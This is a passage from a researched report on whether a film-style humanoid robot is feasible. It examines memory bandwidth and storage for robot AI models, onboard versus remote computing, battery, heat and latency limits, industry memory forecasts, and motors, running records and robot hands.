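Zhou, Chen and colleagues' description of the language model as compute-bound is based on a desktop graphics card, the RTX 4090, whose balance point they put at 330. The card's memory is nearly four times as fast as Thor's, so its processor rarely has to wait for data. Their description is right for the RTX 4090 but, by their own figures, not for Thor. Jiang and colleagues' calculated times show the effect of memory. π0's language model takes about as long on both computers, but the action generator takes 26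 milliseconds on Thor and 7 on the card.

Chiam and colleagues' remark holds for models that process more tokens at once. A fourth camera would raise π0's input to 1,056 tokens, enough to make its language model compute-bound on Thor. Models that generate video process much longer inputs, and Zhou, Chen and colleagues note that this typically makes them compute-bound. DreamZero predicts video before it acts, so it probably needs faster arithmetic first and more memory bandwidth second.

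All the studies found that the action generator is memory-bound by a wide margin on every computer they examined. A chip that could do arithmetic twice as fast but had the same memory would hardly speed up the part of π0 that produces the movements. If premise 3 means that the machine needs very fast memory, the evidence for it is good.

### Storage for logs and maps

Flash storage is much easier to provide. Avnet, a distributor of electronic parts, lists drives of one to four terabytes for humanoids. They must hold the robot's software, a copy of its model, and whatever the robot records. Gasgoo's *A humanoid robot's storage needs match those of ten smart cars* adds raw sensor data and movement logs to the list, and notes that the drives must survive constant vibration.

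Maps take up little of this space. A plain three-dimensional map that divides a house into 5-centimetre cubes and stores one byte per cube takes about 5 megabytes for a house with 200 square metres of floor and 3-metre ceilings. A one-terabyte drive could hold about 200,000 such maps. Adding colours and labelled objects would make each map larger, but a drive could still hold maps of more buildings than the robot is likely to enter.

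Video is the exception. Three cameras, each recording compressed video at 5 megabits a second, would fill a four-terabyte drive in about 25 days. Over the T-800's claimed 120 years, they would produce about 7 petabytes, enough to fill nearly 1,800 such drives. A robot that runs for years therefore has to delete almost all the video it records, and deciding what to keep is the hard part.

### Remembering what happened

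π0 and most other VLAs choose each action from the current camera images alone. If someone hides a block under one of several identical cups, the robot can no longer tell which cup to lift. The film machine would constantly face problems like this, since it has to remember which rooms it has searched and where its target went.

One remedy is to keep the model's internal results from every earlier set of images, so that it can use them all when choosing an action. Jiang and colleagues calculated that if π0 worked this way, the results from each set of three small images would take up about 13 megabytes, nearly 30 times as much as the images themselves.

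| Moments remembered | Time covered at ten a second | Memory for the history | Passes a second on Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current images only | 0.01 GB | 19 |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 1.3 GB | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 13 GB | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 132 GB | Does not fit |

Speed again becomes a limit before capacity does. After 100 seconds, the history fills only a tenth of Thor's memory, but the robot has become too slow for most work because it processes the whole history before every action.

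Dong, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ActMem*, published a more economical method in November. It assumes that the robot rarely needs the old images themselves and mostly needs to know what they imply for its next step. It works like this:

1. A front camera saves a time-stamped frame at regular intervals. In the main test, it saved one a second and covered about two minutes.
2. A vision-language model looks at the saved frames, the current view from a camera on the robot's wrist, and the instruction. It then writes a short description of the current subtask, such as "close the middle drawer".
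3. The model passes its internal results for those few words to an action generator, along with what it has worked out about the current view. The action generator never receives the old frames.
4. The action generator produces 16 actions, the robot performs 10 of them, and the process starts again.

The model's internal results contain information that its words do not. Dong and colleagues examined 100 demonstrations in which a robot pours wine into a mug twice. The camera views after the first and second pours were almost indistinguishable, with a similarity of 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. The internal results had a similarity of only 0.25, even when the researchers made the model write the same sentence both times. The internal results therefore tracked the number of pours, which the text did not state.

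The history made a large difference. On 26 simulated tasks that require memory, ActMem succeeded 71.1% of the time, compared with 21.5% for π0.5. In a separate comparison with less training, ActMem succeeded 52.3% of the time with the full history, 31.2% with only the last ten seconds, and 17.7% with none. On a real robot, it found a hidden block in 75% of 40 attempts, but it succeeded 60% of the time when it had to search a cabinet and remember which drawers it had already checked.

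This makes it slower. Each decision took between 0.33 and 0.52 seconds, depending on the length of the history, while models related to π0.5 with a fixed-size memory took 0.08 to 0.09 seconds. The first version took up to 1.42 seconds. Dong and colleagues sped it up by saving the processed frames, so that each decision handles only the newest ones. The program also checks in a single step whether the previous subtask description still applies, which is faster than writing it again.

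The delay still grows with every saved frame. If it kept growing at the same rate, each decision would take roughly ten seconds with an hour of saved frames. Dong and colleagues say that tasks lasting tens of minutes would need a way to choose which parts of the history to keep and to find them later.

A written diary would solve the storage problem. A 100-byte note every ten seconds for 120 years comes to about 38 gigabytes, which would fit in Thor's DRAM three times over. But someone would still have to build software that writes down the right things and finds the right note in time to act on it. ActMem's results with two minutes of history suggest that such software is a long way off for a robot that has to remember for weeks.

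### Estimates of human memory

People sometimes estimate how much memory a humanlike machine would need from how much a person has. Published estimates of human memory differ by a factor of about 20 million, mainly because they measure different things.

The psychologist Thomas Landauer made the lowest well-known estimate of human memory capacity in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). He used experiments in which people studied text or pictures and then took memory tests, and calculated that they retained about two bits a second. Over a lifetime, allowing for forgetting, this came to about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. His figure covers only what people can show they remember, so it leaves out whatever the brain needs to store and find it.

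Other estimates count the brain's physical storage. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and arrived at 100 terabytes. Thomas Bartol and colleagues replaced that guess with a measurement in *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity* (2015). They looked in rat brain tissue for pairs of synapses that joined the same two neurons and so had the same history of activity. The synapses in each pair were so similar in size that the researchers could distinguish about 26 sizes, which is 4.7 bits per synapse. Multiplying this by 100 trillion synapses gives about 59 terabytes.

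Journalists most often cite 2.5 petabytes, a figure from a 2010 answer by the psychologist Paul Reber in *Scientific American Mind*. It is the weakest of these estimates because Reber started with a billion neurons, although the brain has about 86 billion, and did not show how he reached his result from that number.

Thor's 128 gigabytes are about a thousand times Landauer's figure and less than 1/400 of the figure based on Bartol's measurements. Neither comparison helps much in estimating what a robot needs, because Landauer's figure omits skills such as walking, which a robot has to store in its weights, and the synapse counts include synapses for everything the brain does, such as dreaming and regulating digestion.

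### What the industry expects

Forecasts of how much memory humanoids will contain are more useful here, though many come from companies that sell memory. Counterpoint, a market research firm, is an exception, and its forecasts are the lowest. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the firm expects the average humanoid to have 19 gigabytes of DRAM in 2026 and 39 gigabytes in 2030. Nineteen gigabytes would hold a 14-billion-parameter model at eight bits per parameter, with 5 gigabytes to spare.

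Counterpoint also forecasts the total for all humanoids, at 8,300 terabits in 2026 and 172,000 terabits in 2030. There are eight bits in a byte, so dividing the totals by the averages gives the number of robots:

- 2026: 8,300 terabits ÷ 8 = about 1,040 terabytes, and 1,040 terabytes ÷ 19 gigabytes = about 55,000 robots
- 2030: 172,000 terabits ÷ 8 = 21,500 terabytes, and 21,500 terabytes ÷ 39 gigabytes = about 550,000 robots

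The twentyfold growth that made headlines therefore comes mostly from the number of robots, which rises tenfold while the memory in each one doubles. TrendForce (2025), another research firm, forecast fewer robots, with humanoid shipments not passing 100,000 until around 2032. Some news reports also confuse the units. Infobae's *La advertencia de Elon Musk* (2026) gives Counterpoint's totals in terabytes, which would imply eight times as many robots.

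Micron, which makes both DRAM and flash, expects far more memory per robot. PC Gamer's *Forget about PCs or LLMs, Micron says driverless cars and humanoid bots* reports that in March 2026 Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the average car has about 16 gigabytes of DRAM, while a car that can drive itself without supervision in some conditions needs over 300. He said a humanoid's computer will rival that of a high-end self-driving car. In September, he put the typical figure for such cars at over 200 gigabytes, plus several terabytes of flash. Gasgoo reports that Micron executives also said a humanoid needs about ten times the storage of a car with advanced driver assistance.

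Micron has also estimated that a humanoid may need about 200 gigabytes of DRAM by the end of the decade, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is five times Counterpoint's average for 2030. Both figures could be right if Micron means an advanced robot and most robots sold are simpler, but Micron would profit from the higher figure. So would Samsung, which wants its removable flash drives to become standard in robots within five years, and SK hynix, which is developing memory for Thor with NVIDIA.

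Elon Musk thinks that even Counterpoint's growth forecast is far too low. He called it "silly analysis" and replied with his own prediction about robots' demand for memory. Semana's *Elon Musk anticipa lo que sucederá con los robots humanoides*, which quotes his reply, notes that a prediction is not evidence that robots will become the biggest users of memory.

*Памяти катастрофически не хватает* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, cites an X user's estimate that the world makes about 45 billion gigabytes of DRAM a year. The source is hardly authoritative, but the estimate is good enough for a rough comparison. The prediction would take about 470 million new robots a year, each with 96 gigabytes, to use that much memory. That is roughly five times the number of cars the world builds. Counterpoint's forecast for 2030 implies less than one eight-hundredth of the 470 million. The investment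 strategist Shay Boloor considered a case in which Tesla makes 10 million Optimus robots a year with 72 gigabytes each. They would need 720 million gigabytes, or less than 2% of the estimated supply.

Musk's decisions about Tesla's own chips suggest that each robot will have less memory than planned. Tesla had planned to give AI5, its next chip for Optimus, 144 gigabytes of DRAM. On October 1, Musk announced a cut to 72 gigabytes, calling it the only way to get enough memory for mass production. The next day, he raised the figure to 96. According to TecnoAndroid's *Tesla AI5, Musk cambia ancora idea*, he raised it because Tesla would otherwise have been the only company using the smallest version of that type of memory. These numbers come from Musk's posts, not a specification sheet, so they may change again.

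Musk expected the cut to have little effect on Optimus because the chip's bandwidth stayed the same, and bandwidth matters more to performance than capacity does. The calculations for Thor support that reasoning, as does the fate of AI4.5, a Tesla chip for cars. Musk reduced its memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes in November, saying that limited bandwidth made it hard to use all 32. In early December, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported that Tesla had abandoned the chip. UA.News' *Tesla reportedly cancels AI4.5 car chip development* attributes the decision to insufficient bandwidth on the circuit board after Tesla switched to a different type of memory.

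## Carrying the computer or reaching it by radio

Premise 4 is that the robot can neither carry and power a large enough computer nor depend on a remote one. It is right that the robot can't carry and power data-centre chips, though more because of heat and weight than battery life. A robot that works within range of a good network can depend on a remote computer, but the film's machine can't, because it has no network to use in 1984.

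### What a data-centre chip would do to the battery

Large AI models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Chiam and colleagues say that one of NVIDIA's Blackwell data-centre GPUs draws about 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, at least nine times as much as Thor at full power. They conclude that it would flatten a humanoid's battery "in minutes", but their own figures give a longer time:

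2,000 watt-hours ÷ 1,300 watts = about 1.5 hours

If the robot also used 300 watts to move, the battery would last 75 minutes. It would last about 35 minutes if the robot worked at its two-kilowatt peak the whole time. DreamZero needs two of these GPUs to run at its published speed, and they would empty the battery in about 45 minutes even if the robot stood still. A robot that needs charging every hour would be a poor worker, but it could still do a lot of harm in that time.

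Even a small onboard computer can greatly shorten a small robot's running time. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) measured how much power several onboard computers used and estimated the effect on a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm. Its battery holds 216 watt-hours, and its sensors and motors draw about 30 watts. With a 6-watt board that only passes data to a server, the robot would run for six hours. A computer such as Thor would drain the battery up to 160% faster, which could cut the running time to about 2.3 hours. A humanoid would lose a smaller share of its running time, because its motors already use a few hundred watts.

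### Heat and weight

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Data centres cool Blackwell GPUs by pumping liquid past them. A robot would need its own pump, coolant, radiator and fans. To remove 1.3 kilowatts, the fans would have to move about 70 litres of air a second if the air left the radiator 15°C warmer than it entered. The many motors in the robot's body would also give off heat.

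Batteries would add even more weight. Running the GPU for an eight-hour shift would take 10.4 kilowatt-hours, about five times what a humanoid stores. At roughly 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a good figure for lithium-ion batteries, that is about 50 kilograms of extra batteries. The legs would need stronger motors to carry them, and those motors would use more power. A truck could easily carry this weight, so the limit applies to human-sized bodies and not to robots in general.

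The T-800's power cell would solve the battery problem by supplying electricity for a century, but the robot would still have to get rid of a room heater's worth of heat through a layer of living skin.

### Which parts can run somewhere else

Offloading avoids these problems by leaving the GPU in a building. Chiam and colleagues estimate that the robot would need only a 20- to 30-watt board to process camera images and handle the wireless connection. Whether this works depends on how quickly each part of the control system must receive a response.

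In *Helix*, from February 2025, the humanoid maker Figure reports that its robot's planning layer updates 7 to 9 times a second and its action layer 200 times. *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, adds a balance layer that updates 1,000 times a second. The planning layer therefore has more than 100 milliseconds per update, the action layer has 5 and the balance layer has 1. Jiang and colleagues assume that a message takes 2.5 milliseconds to travel one way over WiFi 7 and 10 milliseconds over 5G. Even over WiFi 7, the balance layer would go through five updates in the 5 milliseconds before a reply arrived, but the planning layer has easily enough time between updates to wait for one.

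Models that produce action chunks can also run remotely, since the robot has movements to carry out while it waits. Jiang and colleagues calculated the delay for π0 on Thor and on a B100, a data-centre GPU that runs the model itself in only 3 milliseconds.

| Where π0 runs | Connection | Delay per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Thor, inside the robot | None | 53 ms |
| B100, nearby | WiFi 7 | 8 ms |
| B100, nearby | 5G | 28 ms |
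| B100, nearby | 4G | 73 ms |
| B100, distant data centre | 4G, then a slow internet route | 273 ms |

A robot with a good connection would therefore react sooner with a remote GPU than with its own computer. A robot can also send new images before the previous answer arrives. In the bottom row, this would raise the rate from about 4 answers a second to 50, but each answer would still be based on images 273 milliseconds old.

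These calculations assume ideal conditions. For instance, the 5G figure leaves less than 5 milliseconds for sending three images, which is only enough if the robot compresses them about tenfold. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) compares a navigation model running onboard real robots with the same model running on a remote server. The server was barely faster, averaging 196 milliseconds against 204 on the onboard Thor computer, and its delay varied more and occasionally spiked. The report concludes that the onboard version is more robust for jobs such as tracking, where a late answer matters most. Tracking a moving person is the film machine's main job.

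Pohland and colleagues tested how a worse connection affects π0.5. The robot had to pass a roll of tape from one arm to the other and put it in a box. It succeeded 80% of the time with a desktop-sized server and an ideal network, and 70% after the researchers added a variable delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way. Replacing the server with an A100, an older data-centre GPU, brought success back to 80%. If they made 20 attempts per setting, as in their onboard tests, the drop is only two attempts and could easily be chance. Delay could plausibly reduce success, though, and the same delay cut a wheeled robot's success at avoiding a hidden obstacle from 100% to 80%.

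Uploading the video may be a bigger problem than the delay in getting an answer. Three cameras needed about 100 megabits a second to send video without losing any image quality, more than the 80 that Jiang and colleagues assume a 5G connection can upload. Compressing the video to 12 or 6.5 megabits a second brought it well below that limit, but the robot succeeded less often.

Dividing a single model between the robot and a server usually makes performance worse. Jiang and colleagues considered running π0's language model on a B100 and its action generator on Thor. The robot would have to download the language model's internal results before each chunk, which would take 44 milliseconds over WiFi 7 and 258 over 5G. That is often slower than running everything on Thor. *Physical AI* (2026) also warns about dividing a model between machines, and recommends that a remote program interpret instructions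 while an onboard model produces the actions. The delay depends on how much data the parts exchange. Helix's planner passes its action layer a single list of numbers, which a radio link could probably carry easily, although Figure runs both parts inside the robot.

### When the link fails

A walking robot loses its connection more often than a robot bolted to the floor. It moves between WiFi access points, and Chiam and colleagues note that each switch can cause a brief delay that uses up all the time allowed for a reply. The 2026 paper *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* points out that a moving robot needs a signal both where it sends its request and where it collects the answer. A robot might request directions in a hallway and be in a stairwell with no signal by the time the reply is ready.

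Chiam and colleagues list several safeguards that a robot needs if it offloads its computing to a server. It has to time the server's replies to detect when they slow down, check for a regular signal from the server to detect when the link is down, and discard any actions that arrive too late to be safe. When the link fails, a simple onboard program has to take over.

That program's job depends on the robot's body. A wheeled robot can usually stop where it is, but a humanoid that cuts power to its legs falls over, possibly onto someone. A humanoid therefore has to keep its balance control onboard and be able to stand still or sit down without help. If it is carrying a pan of hot oil, it also has to be able to put the pan down first, using only its onboard systems.

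*VLA Handover* (2026) describes a way to use the link less. A small model on the robot works alone until a program predicts that it is about to fail. The arm then returns to a starting position, and a larger model on a server takes over for the rest of the attempt. This saves a lot of network traffic, but the robot needs the server when its own model can't handle the task, so losing the connection then would leave it stuck.

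### Seven robots on one chip

In September 2026, Chiam and colleagues tested how many robots one data-centre GPU could serve with DreamZero, a model too demanding for Thor to run in real time. They used a B300, a recent Blackwell GPU, with most of the speed-ups that Ye and colleagues developed.

They assumed a message would take 10 milliseconds to reach the GPU and return. Each pass gives a robot 1.6 seconds of movement, so they allowed a total of 1.6 seconds for the network, the wait for other robots' requests, and the computation. The GPU handled one robot's request at a time. DreamZero's long video inputs keep a B300 fully busy with one robot, so combining requests would save no time.

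The GPU could handle seven robots. With seven, 99% of replies arrived within 1.16 seconds, and no chunk was late. Chiam and colleagues used the 99% figure instead of the typical reply time because a single late chunk is enough to stop a robot. At seven robots per GPU, a server with eight of these GPUs could run 56.

The test has two acknowledged limits. Chiam and colleagues ran DreamZero with a single refinement step but without the retraining that Ye and colleagues used to make one step work, so nobody knows whether the resulting actions were good. The 10-millisecond round trip also requires the GPU to be in or near the building where the robots work.

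The second limit matters less than it seems for keeping the robots moving. With the slowest connection in the table above, the round trip would take about 250 milliseconds instead of 10, and replies would arrive within about 1.4 seconds. That is under the limit, but a real connection that slow would probably have spikes in delay that pushed some replies over it.

A more serious problem is that a delay of up to 1.6 seconds avoids a stall but can still be too long for the robot to react to changes. Ye and colleagues aimed for less than about 200 milliseconds for this reason. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 1.6 metres in 1.16 seconds. Seven robots sharing a GPU could fold laundry, but they would have difficulty catching a moving person.

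Sharing doesn't necessarily save electricity either. A 1.4-kilowatt GPU shared by seven robots uses 200 watts per robot, more than Thor's maximum. The advantage is that this power comes from a wall socket instead of the robots' batteries.

VLAs can share a GPU differently, by having it process several robots' requests together. Chiam and colleagues expect the number of robots served to rise almost in proportion to the number of requests combined. But Pohland and colleagues found that an A100 took 63 milliseconds for one π0.5 request and 158 for four together, so combining them increased its throughput only 1.6 times. The reason may be that arithmetic limits π0.5 on data-centre GPUs more than memory does, as *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) suggests. Even so, 158 milliseconds is close to the 144 that Thor took for one robot, so an A100 could replace four Thors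 with little extra delay from the computing itself.

### What builders have chosen

Robot builders disagree about where the computer should be. Figure runs everything onboard. The original Helix had a planner with 7 billion parameters and an action layer with 80 million, each on its own low-power GPU. The balance layer in Helix 02 has only 10 million parameters. In May 2026, Figure streamed a team of its humanoids sorting packages for eight hours. According to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026), the robots coordinated over a network but ran all their AI onboard.

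Physical Intelligence runs π0.7, its successor to π0.5, on a remote H100, another data-centre GPU. According to *π0.7* (2026), a basic pass takes 38 milliseconds, rising to as much as 127 when the model also uses earlier images and pictures of the robot's next goal. A separate 14-billion-parameter model generates those pictures while the robot keeps moving. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, or 10 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so it would fit in Thor's memory. The company is therefore using the H100 for speed and for the extra model.

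Franka Robotics, which makes robot arms, ran NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 entirely onboard a two-armed robot at the CES trade show in January 2026 (Odeh, 2026, *Franka @ CES 2026*). Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, also plans to use Thor to run larger models on its robots instead of on a server.

Chiam and colleagues expect the biggest developers to offload computation, but they think smaller companies may start with onboard models because their robots do narrow jobs in controlled places. Figure's package sorting fits that pattern, since the robots repeated one job all day. Helix is a partial exception because Figure reports that it picked up thousands of household objects it had never encountered, using only onboard chips. But grasping an unfamiliar object is a much smaller step than doing an unfamiliar job, and the only evidence for Figure's claim is its own tests.

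### The film machine with and without a link

If the T-800 arrived in Los Angeles today, it could use the phone network to reach a remote computer of almost any size. Jiang and colleagues calculate that one B100 could run an 81-billion-parameter version of π0 nearly ten times a second. At 16 bits per parameter, that model would need about 163 gigabytes of memory, more than Thor has. A building full of GPUs could run a far larger planner.

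The machine would then depend on a link that other people could break. Jamming could cut it, as it does with drones. Some drones use a fibre-optic cable instead, but the cable would soon snag if a robot walked through doors and up stairs. A phone company could block the robot's connection, or someone could shut down the data centre. Anyone with direction-finding equipment could also locate a robot that constantly transmits video.

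Cutting the link would not necessarily stop the robot. A safety-minded builder would program it to stand still or sit down when the link is lost, but someone building a weapon could give it a small onboard model that keeps following the last plan. The robot would then be much worse at handling surprises but could still walk and hold things. A remote off switch is reliable only if the onboard program is designed to stop the robot in response.

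A robot that carried all its computing onboard would have none of these weaknesses, but its models would have to fit within roughly the power and memory of Thor. This is the version in the film and in the earlier testable claim. The second half of premise 4 is true of this robot by definition, and whether the first half is true depends on how much a small computer can do.

### Whether the gap is closing

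The main objection to premise 4 is that better software and chips will soon let a robot carry what now needs a data centre. There is good evidence of progress. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, which uses code from July 2026, reports cutting one pass of NVIDIA's robot model from about 126 to 40 milliseconds with no measurable loss of task success. Reorganizing the program and using eight-bit numbers brought the time down to 44 milliseconds. Going to four bits saved only another 4, so further compression may not make this model much faster.

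Progress on models that predict video is more striking. In March 2026, Pohland and colleagues reported that DreamZero took 19.3 seconds per pass on Thor and used more than 120 gigabytes of memory. That is much slower than the earlier estimate of three seconds, probably because they used few of the published speed-ups. On their A100, a pass took 6.2 seconds, close to the 5.7 that Ye and colleagues reported for the unimproved program.

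By the middle of the year, NVIDIA had a smaller model of a similar kind, Cosmos 3 Edge, running entirely on Thor. It has 4 billion parameters, takes up about 9 gigabytes and produces 2.13 seconds of movement in 1.53 seconds, so a robot arm can keep moving without a server. However, the arm has to carry out at least 23 of the 32 actions in each chunk before the next one is ready, which makes it slow to react. Edge is also less capable than a larger version called Nano, completing 22.9% of attempts on 120 simulated tasks compared with Nano's 36.8%.

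Robot chips are also improving. On the tape task, π0.5 took 440 milliseconds per pass on Orin, the generation before Thor, and 144 milliseconds on Thor, which used slightly more power. The success rate rose from 30% on Orin to 80% on Thor, because on Orin the robot kept running out of actions and moving in jerks.

Thor is already about as efficient as the data-centre chips. Chiam and colleagues put its computing power at about a tenth that of a B200, a Blackwell GPU, and it uses about a tenth as much electricity. A robot therefore can't close the gap just by using a data-centre chip design. Both kinds of chip would have to do more computation per watt.

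Running DreamZero at its published speed takes roughly twenty times Thor's computing power. Orin went on sale in 2022 and Thor in 2025, and π0.5 ran about three times as fast on Thor. If each later generation brought the same improvement at the same interval, a robot could carry enough computing power for DreamZero in the mid-2030s. That is a rough guess from one model on two chips, and better software could bring the date forward by years. The estimate covers only running DreamZero, which still fails most unfamiliar tasks.

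## Motors, hands, batteries and heat

Premise 5 is that bodies and physical skills fall short of what the machine would need. The claim about bodies is partly out of date. Motors can already match human limbs in strength and speed, and in 2026 humanoids ran faster than any person ever has. Hands are much further behind, batteries last only hours, and no known power source could run a human-sized machine for the film's 120 years.

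### The 2023 comparison with people

In *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* (2023), researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, compared the human body with 27 legged robots that existed in 2021. Twenty-two of the robots had two legs and five had four. The researchers compared the parts first and then what the whole robots could do.

One of their measures was the cost of transport, which is how much energy a body uses to carry its own weight a given distance:

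cost of transport = power ÷ (mass × gravity × speed)

A lower number is better.

| Measure | People | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Power per kilogram of muscle or motor | 50 W sustained, 100–400 W at peak | 312 W, or about twice that with active cooling |
| Finest detail that touch can locate | 1.8 mm at the fingertip | 0.1 mm with the best sensors |
| Independent joint movements, whole body | About 155 | 57 (Honda's Asimo) |
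| Independent joint movements, one hand | About 27 | 9 (iCub, a child-sized humanoid) |
| Cost of transport, walking | 0.38–0.47 | 0.7 (Cassie, a pair of legs) to 2 (Asimo) |

Many of the robots' parts outperformed their human equivalents, but the complete robots still performed worse than people. The figure for motors overstates their performance because it leaves out the gears, cooling and battery they need. Atlas, one of the best humanoids of the time, ran at no more than 2.5 metres a second, slower than an ordinary jogger. People also outperformed every battery-powered robot at walking when the researchers accounted for how long each could keep going.

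Robert Riener, one of the researchers, told Swissinfo that he had once thought robots would take forever to outperform people but now expected it in the near future. Robots outperformed people at running less than three years later.

### Running

Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoids, in April 2025, gave sceptics reasons for doubt. According to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026), only six of the 21 robots finished, and some lay down at the starting line. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, an average of 2.2 metres a second.

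Lightning, a robot from the phone maker Honor, won the 2026 half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, averaging about 7 metres a second. It finished almost seven minutes faster than the human record of 57:20. The slow times in the 2025 race were a poor guide to how fast humanoids would run a year later.

The course was much easier than a city street. The Thai outlet MGR Online (2026) reports that the robots ran on a separate track from the 12,000 human runners, and that almost all changed batteries along the way. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) says that about 40% of the robots navigated by themselves, while people steered the rest by remote control. A remote-controlled Honor robot finished fastest, in 48:19, but the scoring favoured autonomous robots, so one of those took first place.

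Honor also built Lightning to run. An Honor engineer told PBS (2026) that the team modelled it on outstanding athletes, with legs about 95 centimetres long, and gave it a powerful liquid-cooling system. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, attributed the improvement to engineering effort by Chinese companies (eWeek, *Chinese Humanoid Robot 'Lightning' Outruns Humans, Sets New World Record*). If Fern is right, other gaps that need engineering more than new science could also close quickly once companies invest in them.

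Sprinting improved just as fast. The best time over 100 metres at Beijing's World Humanoid Robot Games fell from 21.5 seconds in 2025 to 8.64 in August 2026, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that several robots, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish line. Some gave off sparks, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers. The film's robot has to chase people around corners and through traffic, which a robot that needs a padded barrier to stop could not do for long.

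### Motors, gears and heat

Heat is the main limit on how hard a robot can work its joints. A motor's torque, or twisting force, is proportional to the electric current through it, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces four times as much heat. A motor also heats up when it holds a weight still, even though it does no mechanical work.

A 10:1 gear cuts the torque the motor needs to a tenth and the heat it produces to about a hundredth, but the joint turns ten times more slowly. The joint also becomes much harder to push from outside, so the gears take more of the shock when a foot lands or a hand hits something. No single type of gear suits the whole body. Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* lists four types in wide use and says that manufacturers have come to agree on which type belongs in which part of the body.

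At KAIST, a South Korean university, Kim, Choi and colleagues (*RAIPAL*, 2026) built a robot arm with 22:1 gears in the upper arm for strength and 7.33:1 gears in the forearm for speed. Each upper-arm unit weighs 1.5 kilograms and can produce 56 newton-metres of torque for 30 minutes, about what it takes to hold 6 kilograms at the end of a one-metre bar. It can produce 180 newton-metres for only 26 seconds before it overheats.

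Kim and colleagues' robot arm weighs 8.9 kilograms in total. It held 20 kilograms for a minute, and its tip reached 20.6 metres a second. Their targets for force and speed were one standard deviation above the average man, and the arm met or beat nearly all of them. They also calculated that, at almost any fraction of its maximum strength, the arm could hold a load for longer than a person could at the same fraction of theirs. So weak arms are no longer a good reason to think a Terminator-style robot is distant. But the arm can hold only 5 kilograms continuously, and it has no hand.

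Legs have a harder time because they carry the whole robot. Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, entered a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that anyone can buy, in the August games. In early trials, its motors overheated and shut down after about 50 metres, and the robot fell over. The team made three changes:

- They retrained the running program to use less torque at the hips, which were the hottest joints.
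- They added plates to carry heat from the leg motors to the outer casing.
- They wrote a program that slowed the robot when the electronics driving its motors passed 120°C.

The G1 then ran 100 metres in 24.3 seconds, reaching the temperature limit just before the end. In the 1,500 metres, its electronics warmed from 53°C to 119°C, and it finished in 7 minutes and 44 seconds. It came seventh out of 35, and none of the robots behind it finished. The race rules required every robot to run without outside control, so the result is decent evidence of what an ordinary humanoid could do alone in 2026.

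Better software can also keep motors cooler on smaller robots. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot carrying 3 kilograms overheated in about 7 minutes with its usual program, but ran for more than 27 minutes with one that took motor temperature into account. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot with wheels on its legs that overheated after 34 minutes at one metre a second under the manufacturer's program. Under a program the researchers had trained, its motor temperature levelled off at around 60°C.

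Liquid cooling removes more heat. According to Yicai Global's *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (2026), Honor's Lightning robot pumps more than 4 litres of coolant a minute. If the coolant is mostly water, it carries away about 1.4 kilowatts for every 5°C it warms. The heat still has to leave through a radiator, which is easy when the robot is running at 7 metres a second because air flows past it, but a clothed robot standing still indoors would need fans.

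### Hands and touch

The Terminator opens doors, drives, handles guns and, in the first film, repairs its own forearm with small tools. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since the 1990s, thinks robot hands are far from being able to do this. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that most industrial robots still use suction cups or two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. He says nobody has made jointed fingers with the strength, toughness and working life that industry needs. Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, but he has also sold thousands of robots with arms and knows what factories will buy.

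Hands are difficult partly because a finger has room only for a tiny motor, which produces little torque and has little metal to absorb its heat. Most human finger muscles are in the forearm, where there is more room, and tendons connect them to the fingers. Robot designers can copy this with cables, but cables stretch and wear out. Supply is also a problem, according to Humanoid.guide, because only a handful of companies make suitable finger motors and new hand designs use up to four times as many of them.

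Touch is harder to judge because Brooks and the ETH Zurich researchers seem to disagree. Brooks says that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also says that no laboratory has built anything close to the sense of touch that skilled handwork needs. The ETH Zurich researchers say that the best artificial sensors easily outperform fingertips.

A sensor that locates pressure to within a tenth of a millimetre is not enough to make a working robot hand. The hand needs sensors all over a curved surface that bends, and they have to survive years of gripping and rubbing. They also need to detect more than pressure, as human skin does when it responds to stretching and to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Researchers at ETH Zurich note that most robots sense contact at only a few places on their bodies.

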